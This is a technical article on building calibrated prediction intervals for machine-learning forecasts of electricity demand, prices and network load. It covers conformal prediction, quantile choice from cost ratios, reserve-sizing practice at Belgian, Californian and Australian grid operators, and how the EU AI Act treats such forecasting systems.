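# Calibrated prediction intervals for machine-learning forecasts in energy and network operations

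## What a prediction interval states and why operators need one

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value a stated share of the time, for example 90%. Forecasters attach these intervals to predictions of electricity demand, wind and solar output, power prices and data network traffic. Machine-learning models now make many of these predictions, but they usually return a *point forecast*, a single value with no statement of uncertainty. The interval has to come from an additional method, and operators can trust the stated percentage much more with some methods than with others.

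Suppose a grid operator's model forecasts demand of 5,000 megawatts (MW) for 18:00 tomorrow. The operator must decide today how much generating capacity to keep ready above that figure, and the forecast alone gives no basis for the decision. If demand on similar evenings has stayed within 50 MW of the forecast, a small margin is enough. If errors have reached 400 MW, the same margin will leave the operator short on some evenings. A network engineer faces a similar decision when the forecast load in ten minutes is 7 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) on a link with a capacity of 10 Gbit/s. Moving traffic to another route has drawbacks and may crowd that route, so the choice depends on the chance that load will exceed 10 Gbit/s, which the engineer can't determine from the forecast alone.

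A grid operator might receive a 90% prediction interval of 4,700 to 5,350 MW for evening demand. If the interval is calibrated and misses are equally likely on either side, demand will exceed 5,350 MW on about one such evening in twenty. The operator can weigh that risk against the cost of spare capacity.

### The terms

A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so outcomes exceed the 0.95 quantile 5% of the time. The usual 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile. The meaning of α varies between papers, which can mislead readers. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025), a review of electricity price forecasting, uses α for the share left out on each side, so α = 0.1 gives an 80% interval. Writers on conformal prediction mostly use α for the total share left out, so α = 0.1 gives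 a 90% interval.

*Nominal coverage* is the share of outcomes that the intervals should contain. *Empirical coverage* is the share of held-out outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Held-out outcomes are those not used to build the model or the intervals. An outcome above or below its interval is a *miss*.

Forecasters report an interval's *width*, the distance between its bounds, as well as its coverage, because any interval can achieve high coverage if it is wide enough. An interval from zero to 20,000 MW would certainly contain tomorrow's demand, but it would be too wide to be useful. If two intervals have equal coverage, the narrower one is better.

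Coverage is also an average, so it can hide situations in which the intervals often miss. *Marginal coverage* is the probability P(Y in C(X)) across all cases, where Y is the outcome, X is what the forecaster knows beforehand and C(X) is the interval. *Conditional coverage* is P(Y in C(X) | X = x), the same probability within a given situation x, such as one hour of the day or a tight supply margin. Suppose intervals contain demand 95% of the time in 21 hours of the day and 55% of the time in the three hours of the evening peak. Their marginal coverage is (21 × 95 + 3 × 55) / 24 = 90%, which meets a 90% target, but they miss 45% of the time at the peak. A forecaster could even reach 90% marginal coverage with useless intervals, by publishing an unlimited range on nine days out of ten, picked at random, and an impossible value on the tenth.

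People often confuse a prediction interval, which gives a range for a single future value, with a *confidence interval*, which gives a range for a mean. For example, 100 comparable winter evenings might have an average demand of 5,000 MW and a standard deviation s of 200 MW. If demand is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is the average plus or minus t·s/√n, or about 40 MW either side, where n is the number of evenings and t, a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, is about 1.98. The 95% prediction interval for the next evening is the average plus or minus t·s·√(1 + 1/n), or about 400 MW either side. With 10,000 evenings, the confidence interval shrinks to about 4 MW either side but the prediction interval barely changes, because more data make the estimate of the average more precise without making individual evenings less variable. An operator who used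 the confidence interval to set a reserve margin would often run short.

### Older ways of making intervals

The simplest method assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution. The forecaster computes the standard deviation of past errors and sets the bounds at 1.64 standard deviations either side of the point forecast for a 90% interval, or 1.96 for 95%. These multipliers are correct only for normal errors, and price errors are often lopsided, with occasional very large values. A single standard deviation for the whole day also tends to be too big for the night and too small for the evening peak. The multipliers treat the standard deviation as known, but the forecaster has only estimated it. That estimate tends to be too low if the errors come from the model's training data, because a flexible model fits those data more closely than new data.

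The *bootstrap* builds an interval from past forecast errors instead of assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The forecaster draws past errors at random, with replacement, and adds them to the forecast to simulate outcomes, often also refitting the model on resampled data. The quantiles of the simulated outcomes give the limits of the interval. These outcomes can vary only as much as the past data allow, so the interval becomes unreliable when the market or the weather changes.

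A *Bayesian* model starts with a prior distribution over its parameters, updates it with the data using Bayes' theorem, and averages its predictions over the updated distribution, so uncertainty about the parameters widens the interval. A 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the outcome, given the model and the prior. If the model is wrong, such intervals may contain more or fewer than 90% of real outcomes. O'Connor and colleagues raise this objection to parametric methods in general, including Bayesian ones, because their validity depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the data.

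*Quantile regression* estimates the bounds directly, without assuming a shape for the errors. To learn the 0.95 quantile, the forecaster trains a model with a penalty of 0.95 per unit when the outcome lies above the estimate and 0.05 per unit when it lies below. Because estimating too low is penalized nineteen times as heavily as estimating too high, the total penalty is smallest when about one outcome in twenty lies above the estimate. *Quantile regression averaging* (QRA) applies the same regression to the outputs of several forecasting models, with separate weights for each quantile. It became popular in price forecasting after the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014.

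Both methods roughly match their quantile levels on the data used for fitting, but this does not guarantee a match in the following month. They also have few observations in the tails, since a year of prices for one hour of the day holds only about 18 values above the 0.95 quantile. In tests on electricity prices, QRA intervals have covered less than their nominal share. O'Connor and colleagues survey the field and find that many established methods offer no coverage guarantee, particularly where data are scarce, and often struggle when price behaviour keeps changing. A well-specified quantile regression in a calm market may still cover very nearly its nominal share, but the user has to check its coverage to know.

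*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that set interval width from a model's errors on data it did not see in training. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998, and in 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added one that needs less computation because it trains the underlying model only once. The coverage guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the values is equally probable. If 19 past values and the next one are exchangeable, the next has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest and a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest, so it falls between the past extremes 90% of the time. O'Connor and colleagues write that conformal intervals meet their level regardless of the underlying distribution. This is true for a distribution of any shape, but the guarantee also requires that the distribution not change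 over time. Demand in January and demand in July are not exchangeable, so the basic guarantee does not carry over directly to a time series. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over all forecasts (*marginal coverage*), so intervals for the evening peak can miss more often than the stated level implies.

### Power markets, reserves and links

In a day-ahead power market, generators and buyers submit offers and bids for each period of the following day, traditionally each hour. An algorithm (EUPHEMIA, in Europe) clears the market, and the most expensive accepted offer generally sets the price for everyone in the zone. That offer is cheap when there is plenty of wind, but when spare supply runs low it comes from a costly plant, and the price can jump to many times its usual level. One auction sets all of the next day's prices, so a forecaster has to issue the whole day's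 intervals before it closes and cannot use the morning's price to correct the evening's forecast. Trading continues in the intraday market, which often closes 15 to 60 minutes before delivery. After that, the *transmission system operator*, the company that runs the high-voltage grid, corrects any remaining imbalance through the balancing market, with settlement periods as short as five minutes. Balancing prices reflect the cost of these last-minute corrections, and O'Connor and colleagues describe them as extremely volatile and especially hard to forecast.

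Grid operators hold reserves because supply must match demand at every moment and forecasts are never exact. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and a large enough fall trips equipment and can force the operator to cut customers off. The operator therefore pays some power stations, batteries and large consumers to stand by to raise or lower their output or consumption within seconds or minutes. Upward reserve covers a shortage, and downward reserve covers a surplus. The amount the operator buys depends partly on the largest single failure the system must survive, such as the loss of a big power station, and partly on how far demand, wind and sun may differ from their forecasts. To size the reserve for forecast error, the operator needs a quantile of that error for each direction.

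A network link has a fixed capacity, say 10 Gbit/s. When data arrive faster than that, the router at its entrance stores the excess in a buffer. With arrivals at 10.5 Gbit/s, a buffer of one gigabit fills in two seconds, and the router then discards packets, which users notice as slow pages and broken calls. Operators therefore leave spare capacity, and when they expect a link to fill they can reroute traffic, assign more capacity where the equipment allows it, or order an upgrade, which takes much longer. Load measurements are usually averages over some minutes, so a link with an average load of 8 Gbit/s may have overflowed for several seconds. Measured load also can't exceed capacity, and many applications send data more slowly once packets are lost, so the record of a full link understates what users wanted to send. A prediction interval fitted to that record will describe the traffic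 that got through, but operators deciding on an upgrade need to know the traffic users wanted to send.

### Which failures threaten supply

A bad forecast of demand, renewable output or link load can endanger the service. Some customers lose power if demand exceeds the upper bound by more than the reserves can absorb, and some lose their connection if a link overflows. A bad price forecast mainly costs money, as when a battery owner charges in the wrong hour or a retailer buys too little in advance. The distinction is not absolute, since traders act on forecasts and their trades affect how much power stations generate, but it still matters for the standard of evidence one should ask for and for the law.

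The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heavier duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems intended as *safety components* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2). Whether a forecast can be a safety component depends on a definition that legislators rewrote in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation and service efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

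The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, come closest to an official answer on whether forecasting systems are high-risk. The Commission excluded from the high-risk category systems that forecast energy demand to optimise the grid, predict energy consumption to assist staff, or predict the load on a network. It also excluded systems that forecast grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals under human supervision. It accepted that an error in those forecasts could mislead market players and affect grid stability, but considered the link between such a system and any harm too indirect. The examples do not include price forecasts, but these are even less directly linked to physical harm. The Commission would also limit the category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

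Most of these forecasts appear to fall outside the high-risk category, though the draft protects them less than its list suggests. The Commission excluded demand forecasting because "the core safety functions are handled separately". That reasoning would not apply to an operator whose forecast set the reserves automatically with no independent check, and the overriding paragraph added in July might well make such a system high-risk. The examples also conflict in borderline cases. The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or grid stability as high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check as not high-risk.

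Where the duties apply, the European Union has postponed their start for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A system already on the market or in service by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Such high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

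## Choosing the coverage level from the decision it feeds

Forecasters often publish 90% or 95% intervals out of habit. An operator deciding how much capacity to hold needs a particular quantile, and the costs of holding too little and too much determine which one.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose an operator makes q MW of capacity ready and demand turns out to be D. Each missing megawatt costs c_u and each unused megawatt costs c_o, so the total cost is c_u × (D − q) if demand exceeds q and c_o × (q − D) if it does not. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is at most q. One more megawatt saves c_u when demand exceeds q, which has probability 1 − F(q), and wastes c_o otherwise. The operator should keep adding capacity until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

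c_u × (1 − F(q)) = c_o × F(q), which gives F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

The cheapest amount to hold is therefore the c_u/(c_u + c_o) quantile of demand. Operations researchers call this choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so an operator can apply the rule knowing only that a shortage costs about nine times as much as an excess.

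Reserve usually costs the same whether or not the operator uses it. Suppose it costs k per megawatt and each missing megawatt causes damage v. Then the cost of holding one megawatt too many, c_o, is k, and the net cost of holding one too few, c_u, is v − k, because the operator saves the k it would have spent on that megawatt. The right quantile is therefore 1 − k/v.

Quantile regression is trained on the same cost, in different units. Dividing the operator's cost by c_u + c_o gives τ × (D − q) when demand exceeds q and (1 − τ) × (q − D) when it does not, where τ = c_u/(c_u + c_o). This is the *pinball loss*, and with τ = 0.95 it is the penalty of 0.95 and 0.05 per unit described earlier. A model trained on pinball loss at this τ is therefore fitted to the operator's own costs. Its average pinball loss on held-out data, multiplied by c_u + c_o, is the average cost the operator would have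 incurred by following it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, the grid operator has a demand forecast of 5,000 MW for tomorrow evening. The forecast errors (demand minus forecast) on 19 comparable evenings were −310, −240, −190, −150, −120, −90, −60, −40, −20, 0, 20, 50, 80, 110, 150, 190, 240, 320 and 460 MW. Each unused megawatt costs €1, and each missing megawatt costs €9 in one case and €99 in another. The table shows what the total cost over the 19 evenings would have been if the operator had held the same reserve every evening, equal to one of these errors.

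| Rank of error | Reserve above forecast (MW) | Evenings short | Missing (MW, total) | Unused (MW, total) | Cost at 9 to 1 (€) | Cost at 99 to 1 (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0 | 9 | 1,620 | 1,220 | 15,800 | 161,600 |
| 16th | 190 | 3 | 450 | 3,660 | 7,710 | 48,210 |
| 17th | 240 | 2 | 300 | 4,460 | 7,160 | 34,160 |
| 18th | 320 | 1 | 140 | 5,820 | 7,080 | 19,680 |
| 19th | 460 | 0 | 0 | 8,340 | 8,340 | 8,340 |

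At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the rule gives the 0.90 quantile, and the cheapest reserve is 320 MW, the 18th smallest of the 19 errors. If the next evening is exchangeable with these 19, its error has an 18 in 20 chance of falling below that value. Adding the reserve to the forecast gives the upper bound of the central 80% interval, which runs from 4,760 to 5,320 MW and leaves out 10% on each side.

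At a cost ratio of 99 to 1, the rule gives the 0.99 quantile, and the cheapest reserve in the table is 460 MW, the largest error on record. That is probably too small, because the next evening's error has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the largest of 19 past errors, but the costs justify a chance of only 1 in 100. The operator would need at least 99 past evenings for the largest error to give that much protection.

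If this operator used a 90% interval out of habit, it would set its reserve at the upper bound, the 0.95 quantile, which is 460 MW on these data. That reserve is right only if a shortage costs 19 times as much as an excess. At 9 to 1 it costs 18% more than the best reserve, and at 99 to 1 it leaves the operator short about five times as often as the best reserve would.

The rule also holds only if every missing megawatt costs the same. An operator might buy the first 50 MW from a neighbouring grid at a high price and have to disconnect customers to cover the last 50. When costs rise like this, the operator has to weight the cost of each possible shortfall by its probability, which requires the whole upper tail of the distribution.

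### One-sided and two-sided bounds

An operator buying upward reserve needs only an upper bound. A central interval includes one, but its coverage does not determine how the misses are split between the two sides. Outcomes might fall below a 90% interval 1% of the time and above it 9% of the time, which would make its upper bound the 0.91 quantile instead of the 0.95. This can easily happen when errors are skewed, as with electricity prices. When only one direction matters, it is safer to use a one-sided bound and check its coverage separately.

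Operators who buy reserve in both directions face two decisions with different costs. If a shortage of upward reserve costs 99 times as much as an excess, and a shortage of downward reserve costs 9 times as much as an excess, the interval's bounds should be the 0.10 and 0.99 quantiles. These costs therefore set the interval's coverage at 89%.

Some tasks call for a two-sided interval. An engineer who uses forecasts to spot faulty meters wants an alarm whenever a reading is too high or too low, and can choose the coverage level based on how many false alarms staff can handle. With readings every 15 minutes, a 99% interval produces about one false alarm per meter per day. A plan that fails if demand leaves the predicted range in any hour needs a band that covers all 24 hours together, which is wider than separate hourly intervals at the same coverage level.

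Sometimes the budget is set before the coverage level. An operator who can afford only 200 MW in the example needs to estimate how often that will fall short. Based on the record, the estimate is about 16% of the time (3 evenings in 19). This is harder to estimate when the range changes with each forecast. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this reversed problem for radio networks in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*. A base station might, for example, aim its beam at a set of places where a user could be. A larger set needs a wider beam, which lowers transmission capacity, so the operator limits the size of the set and then estimates the chance that the user is outside it. Their conformal estimates had guarantees that hold for any data distribution and were about as accurate as estimates taken directly from the model's probabilities.

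### How grid operators set their reserves

Every morning, Belgium's transmission system operator, Elia, calculates the next day's *frequency restoration reserve*, which brings the grid back into balance after a disturbance. It takes the largest of three amounts: one from a probabilistic forecast, one that covers the largest single failure, and one that would have covered 99% of past imbalances in each direction (Elia, 2024).

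Elia bases its probabilistic forecast on two years of imbalances at 15-minute intervals. For each quarter-hour of the next day, it selects past cases with similar forecasts of wind, sun, load and temperature at a similar time of day. It uses two machine-learning methods to do this, one that sorts the record into 15 clusters and one that finds the 3,500 most similar cases. Elia smooths the selected imbalances into a distribution and combines it with the risk of power station and cable outages. It then separates shortages from surpluses and takes the 0.99 quantile of each. If shortages and surpluses are equally common, the worst 1% of shortages make up only 0.5% of all quarter-hours, so the 0.99 quantile for shortages is the 0.995 quantile of the whole distribution. Elia also applies the highest quarter-hour figure in each four-hour block to the whole block, which adds a further margin.

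For the automatic part of this reserve, Elia instead trains gradient-boosted decision trees on pinball loss to predict the 0.99 quantile of the need in each five-minute period, with a separate model for downward needs. It then averages the predictions over the day, so the reserve is below the 0.99 quantile in the riskiest periods. It multiplies the result by two correction factors, each between 80% and 120%, which depend on how well it kept the grid in balance over the past year and the past month. Neither factor measures how often the need exceeded the predicted quantile.

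The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) introduced its flexible ramping product in November 2016 and was still settling payments for it in February 2026, according to CAISO's *Section 12 Flexible Ramping Product* (2026). The product reserves capacity for errors in the forecast of *net load*, which is demand minus wind and large-scale solar output. Until February 2023, CAISO set the requirement from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of errors for the same hour over the last 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days. It then switched to a "mosaic" quantile regression on 180 days of data so that the requirement would respond to current forecasts.

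The regression has two steps. CAISO first fits separate quantile regressions for the errors in load (L), wind (W) and solar (S), each as a quadratic function of its own forecast. It combines these estimates with historical percentiles in a new variable, MOSAIC = NL_H − (L_H − W_H − S_H) + (L_Q − W_Q − S_Q), where NL is net load, H marks a plain historical percentile and Q a regression estimate. A second quantile regression then predicts the net load error from this variable. CAISO caps the result at limits taken from the top 1% of errors over the past 90 and 180 days, and does not let the upward requirement fall below zero. Without these limits, the regression produced values from −870,000 to 400,000 MW.

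CAISO's market monitor has published the most detailed check of any of these methods. In *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, Jeong (2023) rebuilt the regression and compared it with plain percentiles of the same 180 days. The test used only out-of-sample data from February to September 2023. The table gives the 15-minute market results, with the regression first and the plain percentiles second.

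| Direction and hours | Coverage | Average requirement (MW) | Average size of a miss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, all hours | 96% / 97% | 1,367 / 1,510 | 320 / 310 |
| Downward, all hours | 96% / 97% | 1,243 / 1,363 | 465 / 456 |
| Upward, 16:00 to 21:00 | 95% / 96% | 1,765 / 1,801 | 424 / 375 |
| Downward, 16:00 to 21:00 | 97% / 98% | 1,308 / 1,352 | 382 / 319 |

The table reports the two bounds separately, and each should cover 97.5% of outcomes on its own side. CAISO's list of performance measures also uses 97.5% as its example of a coverage target. Jeong compared the figures with 95%, which is the goal for the two bounds together, and judged the two methods' coverage to be similar, at about 96%. The regression's upper bound missed 4% of the time instead of 2.5%, and 5% of the time in the evening peak, when its misses were also larger. The two bounds together covered roughly 92%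 of outcomes.

Jeong also doubted that the regression had learned much. Only 35% of its coefficients differed significantly from zero. The 2.5th percentile depends on about five of the roughly 205 weekend observations and about 13 of the 514 weekday observations. CAISO had compared the regression with other models before adopting it, but the data for that comparison were calculated by subtracting the forecast for the wrong interval. Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to plain percentiles until it had a better model. Slides on day-ahead uncertainty by CAISO (2023) also reported that the two methods had similar coverage over long periods but differed greatly on the days when supply was tightest.

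CAISO comes closest to using the cost-ratio rule. It buys the flexible ramping product along a demand curve that weighs the estimated costs of different amounts against the probabilities of different net loads. Jeong argued that good probabilities are worth having for such a purchase. Jeong recommended a much simpler margin for CAISO's test of whether each area has brought enough resources to the market, which is not based on such a curve or on a specific reliability standard.

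The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses a one-sided bound to decide when to warn of a possible shortage. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) define a region's excess supply as its available generation plus possible imports minus demand. AEMO uses quantile regression to estimate, at a 95% confidence level, how far its forecast of excess supply may be too high for every half-hour from 30 minutes to 72 hours ahead. The inputs include temperature, sunshine, expected wind and solar output, and the current error in the demand forecast. AEMO retrains the model every quarter, typically on five years of data. It can declare a second-level lack of reserve (LOR2) when forecast reserves fall below the greater of the 95% bound and the loss from the largest credible failure.

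AEMO's reasoning about the level resembles the cost-ratio rule without the numbers. It must balance the risk of cutting customers off because it failed to act against the risk of unnecessary warnings, and must review the level at least once a year. The published checks are little evidence of coverage, because they compare the new model with the one it replaced, and two models can agree without either covering 95% of errors. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) compared how many half-hours of 2023 the new model and the old one, a Bayesian network, would each have flagged as LOR2. AEMO also added the time and date as an input partly because this brought the results closer to those of the old model.

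**The Nordic countries and the Netherlands.** The Nordic operators tested quantiles from 50% to 100% on imbalances from 2023 and 2024 and chose 99.5%, according to ACER's *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026*. Levels of 99% or less consistently threatened operational security limits, while 100% let a few outliers inflate the reserve. For the Netherlands, a rule in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2026), sets minimum amounts of automatic reserve using the 0.5th percentile for one direction and the 99.5th for the other.

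The Belgian, Californian and Australian methods take quantiles from past errors or fit them by regression. None includes a conformal step to correct those quantiles using a separate calibration set. Under the cost-ratio rule, a one-sided level of 95% would suit a shortage that costs 19 times as much as an excess. The corresponding ratios would be 39 for 97.5% and 199 for 99.5%. The levels differ partly because they feed different decisions. AEMO's bound triggers a warning, while Elia's determines how much reserve Elia has available.

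### Coverage and the quality of the decision

A forecast can have correct coverage without being useful. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that ignores all current information and always reports the long-run distribution. It is perfectly calibrated, because outcomes follow that distribution over time. A grid operator who relied on it would hold the same reserve every day, paying for too much in calm weather and running short during storms.

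An interval also leaves out information that some decisions need. Simeone shows that a *risk-neutral* decision maker, who wants the best average result, generally needs the full probability distribution given what is known at the time. The cost-ratio rule is a special case in which a single quantile is enough. A battery owner who trades every day is close to risk-neutral, since good and bad days average out. But the best schedule depends on prices in many hours, and no single interval contains all that information.

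Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, reply that prediction sets, of which intervals are one kind, are the right tool when a decision maker instead wants the best result that can be guaranteed with a stated probability, say 95%. Financiers call this result *value at risk*. They prove that this decision maker loses nothing by using a well-chosen prediction set and picking the action with the best worst-case result within it.

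If a prediction set contains the outcome with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the result is no worse than the worst case in the set. Conversely, the best possible action achieves some level of performance 95% of the time, and the outcomes for which it reaches that level form a set with 95% coverage, so some valid set leads to the best action. That set depends on the costs. For an operator who loses only from shortages, it includes everything below an upper bound, so this theory also leads to a one-sided bound.

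This reply fits reserve rules well, since a requirement to cover 99% of imbalances is a target of this kind. But it ignores how bad the cases it leaves uncovered are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore look for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage allows. If α is the permitted share of misses, that worst case puts probability 1 − α on the most harmful outcome inside the set and α on the most harmful one outside it. The expected loss is then worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside), with the second term counted only when it is positive.

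In an invented example with a 95% interval, plan A loses at most €10,000 if demand stays inside the interval and €2 million if it does not. Plan B loses at most €20,000 inside and €100,000 outside. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues selects A because it uses only the losses inside the interval. The formula of Wang and Dobriban gives €109,500 for A and €24,000 for B, so it selects B. B is surely the better plan for a grid operator if demand outside the interval may lead to blackouts. But the formula requires an estimate of the worst loss outside the interval, which may be hard to make.

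Both approaches also depend on how the misses are distributed across situations. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for intervals that reach their coverage level in every situation, then apply it to conformal sets that reach it only on average. The rule still reduced critical mistakes in their tests on medical diagnosis and safety-critical tasks. Kiyani and colleagues prove a version of their result for average coverage, but its guarantee also holds only on average.

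Choosing a coverage level is also harder when the decision changes the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) studies such cases, and AEMO's warnings may be one. If generators respond to a warning by offering more capacity, the shortage may never occur, and the forecast will look wrong in the record even though it was right when AEMO made it.

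## Building a conformal interval step by step

*Split conformal prediction*, the most widely used form of conformal prediction, adds the calibration step that the grid operators' methods lack. It needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it works with any forecasting model.

### The procedure

The forecaster chooses the permitted share of misses, α, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and then follows four steps:

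1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the model on the training set alone.
2. Forecast each of the n cases in the calibration set and compute its absolute error, |outcome − forecast|.
3. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this error q.
4. For each new case, publish the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q.

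Suppose the grid operator kept the 19 evenings from the earlier reserve example out of the training data. The absolute errors, from smallest to largest, are 0, 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80, 90, 110, 120, 150, 150, 190, 190, 240, 240, 310, 320 and 460 MW. For a 90% interval, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 320 MW. If the forecast for tomorrow evening is 5,000 MW, the interval runs from 4,680 to 5,320 MW.

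The formula uses n + 1 because the new error is ranked together with the n calibration errors. This matters most when the calibration set is small. With 10 calibration errors, a new error has only a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of being no larger than the 9th smallest, even though 90% of the calibration errors are. For 90% coverage, the formula gives k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so the interval uses the largest calibration error, which covers the new error 10 times in 11 (91%).

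Sometimes k is larger than n. For example, 19 errors at the 99% level give k = 20, but there is no 20th error. In this case, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, make the interval infinitely wide, because no finite width guarantees the coverage. A finite interval requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration errors, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. The 99.5% level that the Nordic operators chose for their reserves requires 199.

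Data used for calibration can't be used for training. Lei and colleagues divide the data in half, but suggest giving more to training when the model is complex. Kath and Ziel (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations*, found that 75% for training and 25% for calibration worked best for electricity prices. As a rule of thumb, they expect the method to need 25% to 50% more observations than other methods, and they warn that a few outliers can dominate a small calibration set. They divided the data at random so that both parts would contain every season. Because a random split doesn't ensure that future data will resemble either part, a realistic test has to be chronological.

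The original method, *full conformal prediction*, does not split the data. For every candidate value of the outcome, the forecaster adds it to the data, retrains the model and keeps the value if its error is not unusually large. When Lei and colleagues compared the two methods using a regularised linear model with 500 observations and 490 variables, the full version took about 1,000 times as long, but average interval widths differed by less than 4%.

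### Why the coverage is guaranteed

The proof compares the new forecast's absolute error, which is still unknown, with the n calibration errors. The model is fixed after training, so each error depends only on its own case. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, their n + 1 errors are exchangeable too. If there are also no ties, the new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so its probability of being among the k smallest is k/(n + 1).

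The new outcome lies inside its interval exactly when its error is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration error. This happens exactly when the new error is among the k smallest of all n + 1, because at most k − 1 calibration errors are then below it. The coverage is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up,

1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 errors and k = 18, coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. If some errors are equal, coverage can only be higher, so the lower limit still holds, but the upper limit may not.

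The proof uses exchangeability only once, to show that the new error is equally likely to take any rank. The remaining steps only count ranks. The proof holds for a model of any quality, because a bad model just has large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals.

This assumption is easy to violate. If a forecaster calibrates on the training data, the old errors are too small, and a new error is likely to rank near the top among them. Lei and colleagues warn that coverage can then fall far below the stated level. The same can happen when conditions change after calibration. Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, therefore stress that time series need a modified method.

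### How many calibration errors are enough

The 90% guarantee averages over possible calibration sets and new cases, but an operator has only one calibration set. If its 19 evenings happened to be unusually calm, q will be too small, and every interval will be too narrow until the operator recalibrates. Because all the intervals share the same q, future misses are linked even when the forecast errors are independent, as Marques (2023) notes in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*.

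For one fixed calibration set, coverage is the probability that a new error is at most q. With independent errors from a continuous distribution, this probability behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. It follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1) and standard deviation

√[k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))].

For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 6.5 percentage points with n = 19 calibration errors, 3.0 points with n = 99 and 0.95 points with n = 999. With 19 errors, about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. Marques proved that the long-run share of covered outcomes has the same Beta distribution whenever the data are exchangeable, even if they are not independent.

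Marques also worked out how many calibration errors a forecaster needs for coverage to fall within a given distance of its target. The table gives the numbers needed to do this with 90% probability.

| Nominal coverage | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 170 | 4,326 | 17,314 |
| 90% | 11 | 90 | 2,429 | 9,733 |
| 95% | 19 | 22 | 1,270 | 5,125 |

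*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically puts the coverage of a 90% interval between 88% and 92%.

These numbers are hard to reach in energy forecasting. A forecaster who calibrates each hour of the day separately gets one error per hour per day. Ninety days are enough to bring coverage within 5 points of 90%, but coming within 1 point takes 2,429 errors, or more than six and a half years, and the market will have changed by then. Pooling all 24 hours yields that many errors in about 100 days. However, errors in neighbouring hours tend to be correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent errors. Pooling also gives the night and the evening peak intervals of the same width.

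An operator may want to be 95% sure that its own calibration set gives at least 90% coverage. With 19 errors, even setting q to the largest leaves a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that coverage falls below 90%. The operator needs at least 29 errors, and with exactly 29 it must set q to the largest.

### Normalised scores

The basic interval has the same width every evening, so it is likely to be too wide on evenings that are easy to forecast and too narrow on hard ones.

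Forecasters can replace the absolute error with another *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how badly an outcome disagrees with its forecast. The rank argument works for any score, provided that the forecaster chooses its formula without using the calibration set. The interval then consists of all values whose score is at most q. In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the choice of score "the single most important decision" in applying the method. The guarantee would hold even for a score made of random noise, but the intervals would be useless.

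A *normalised score* divides the error by its predicted size:

score = |y − f(x)| / σ(x), which gives the interval f(x) ± q × σ(x).

Here y is the outcome, f(x) is the forecast and σ(x) is the error size that a second model predicts from the same information x. If q is 2, an evening with a predicted error of 80 MW gets an interval of ±160 MW, and one with a predicted error of 220 MW gets ±440 MW. Instead of training a second model, forecasters can use the spread of several models' forecasts as σ(x).

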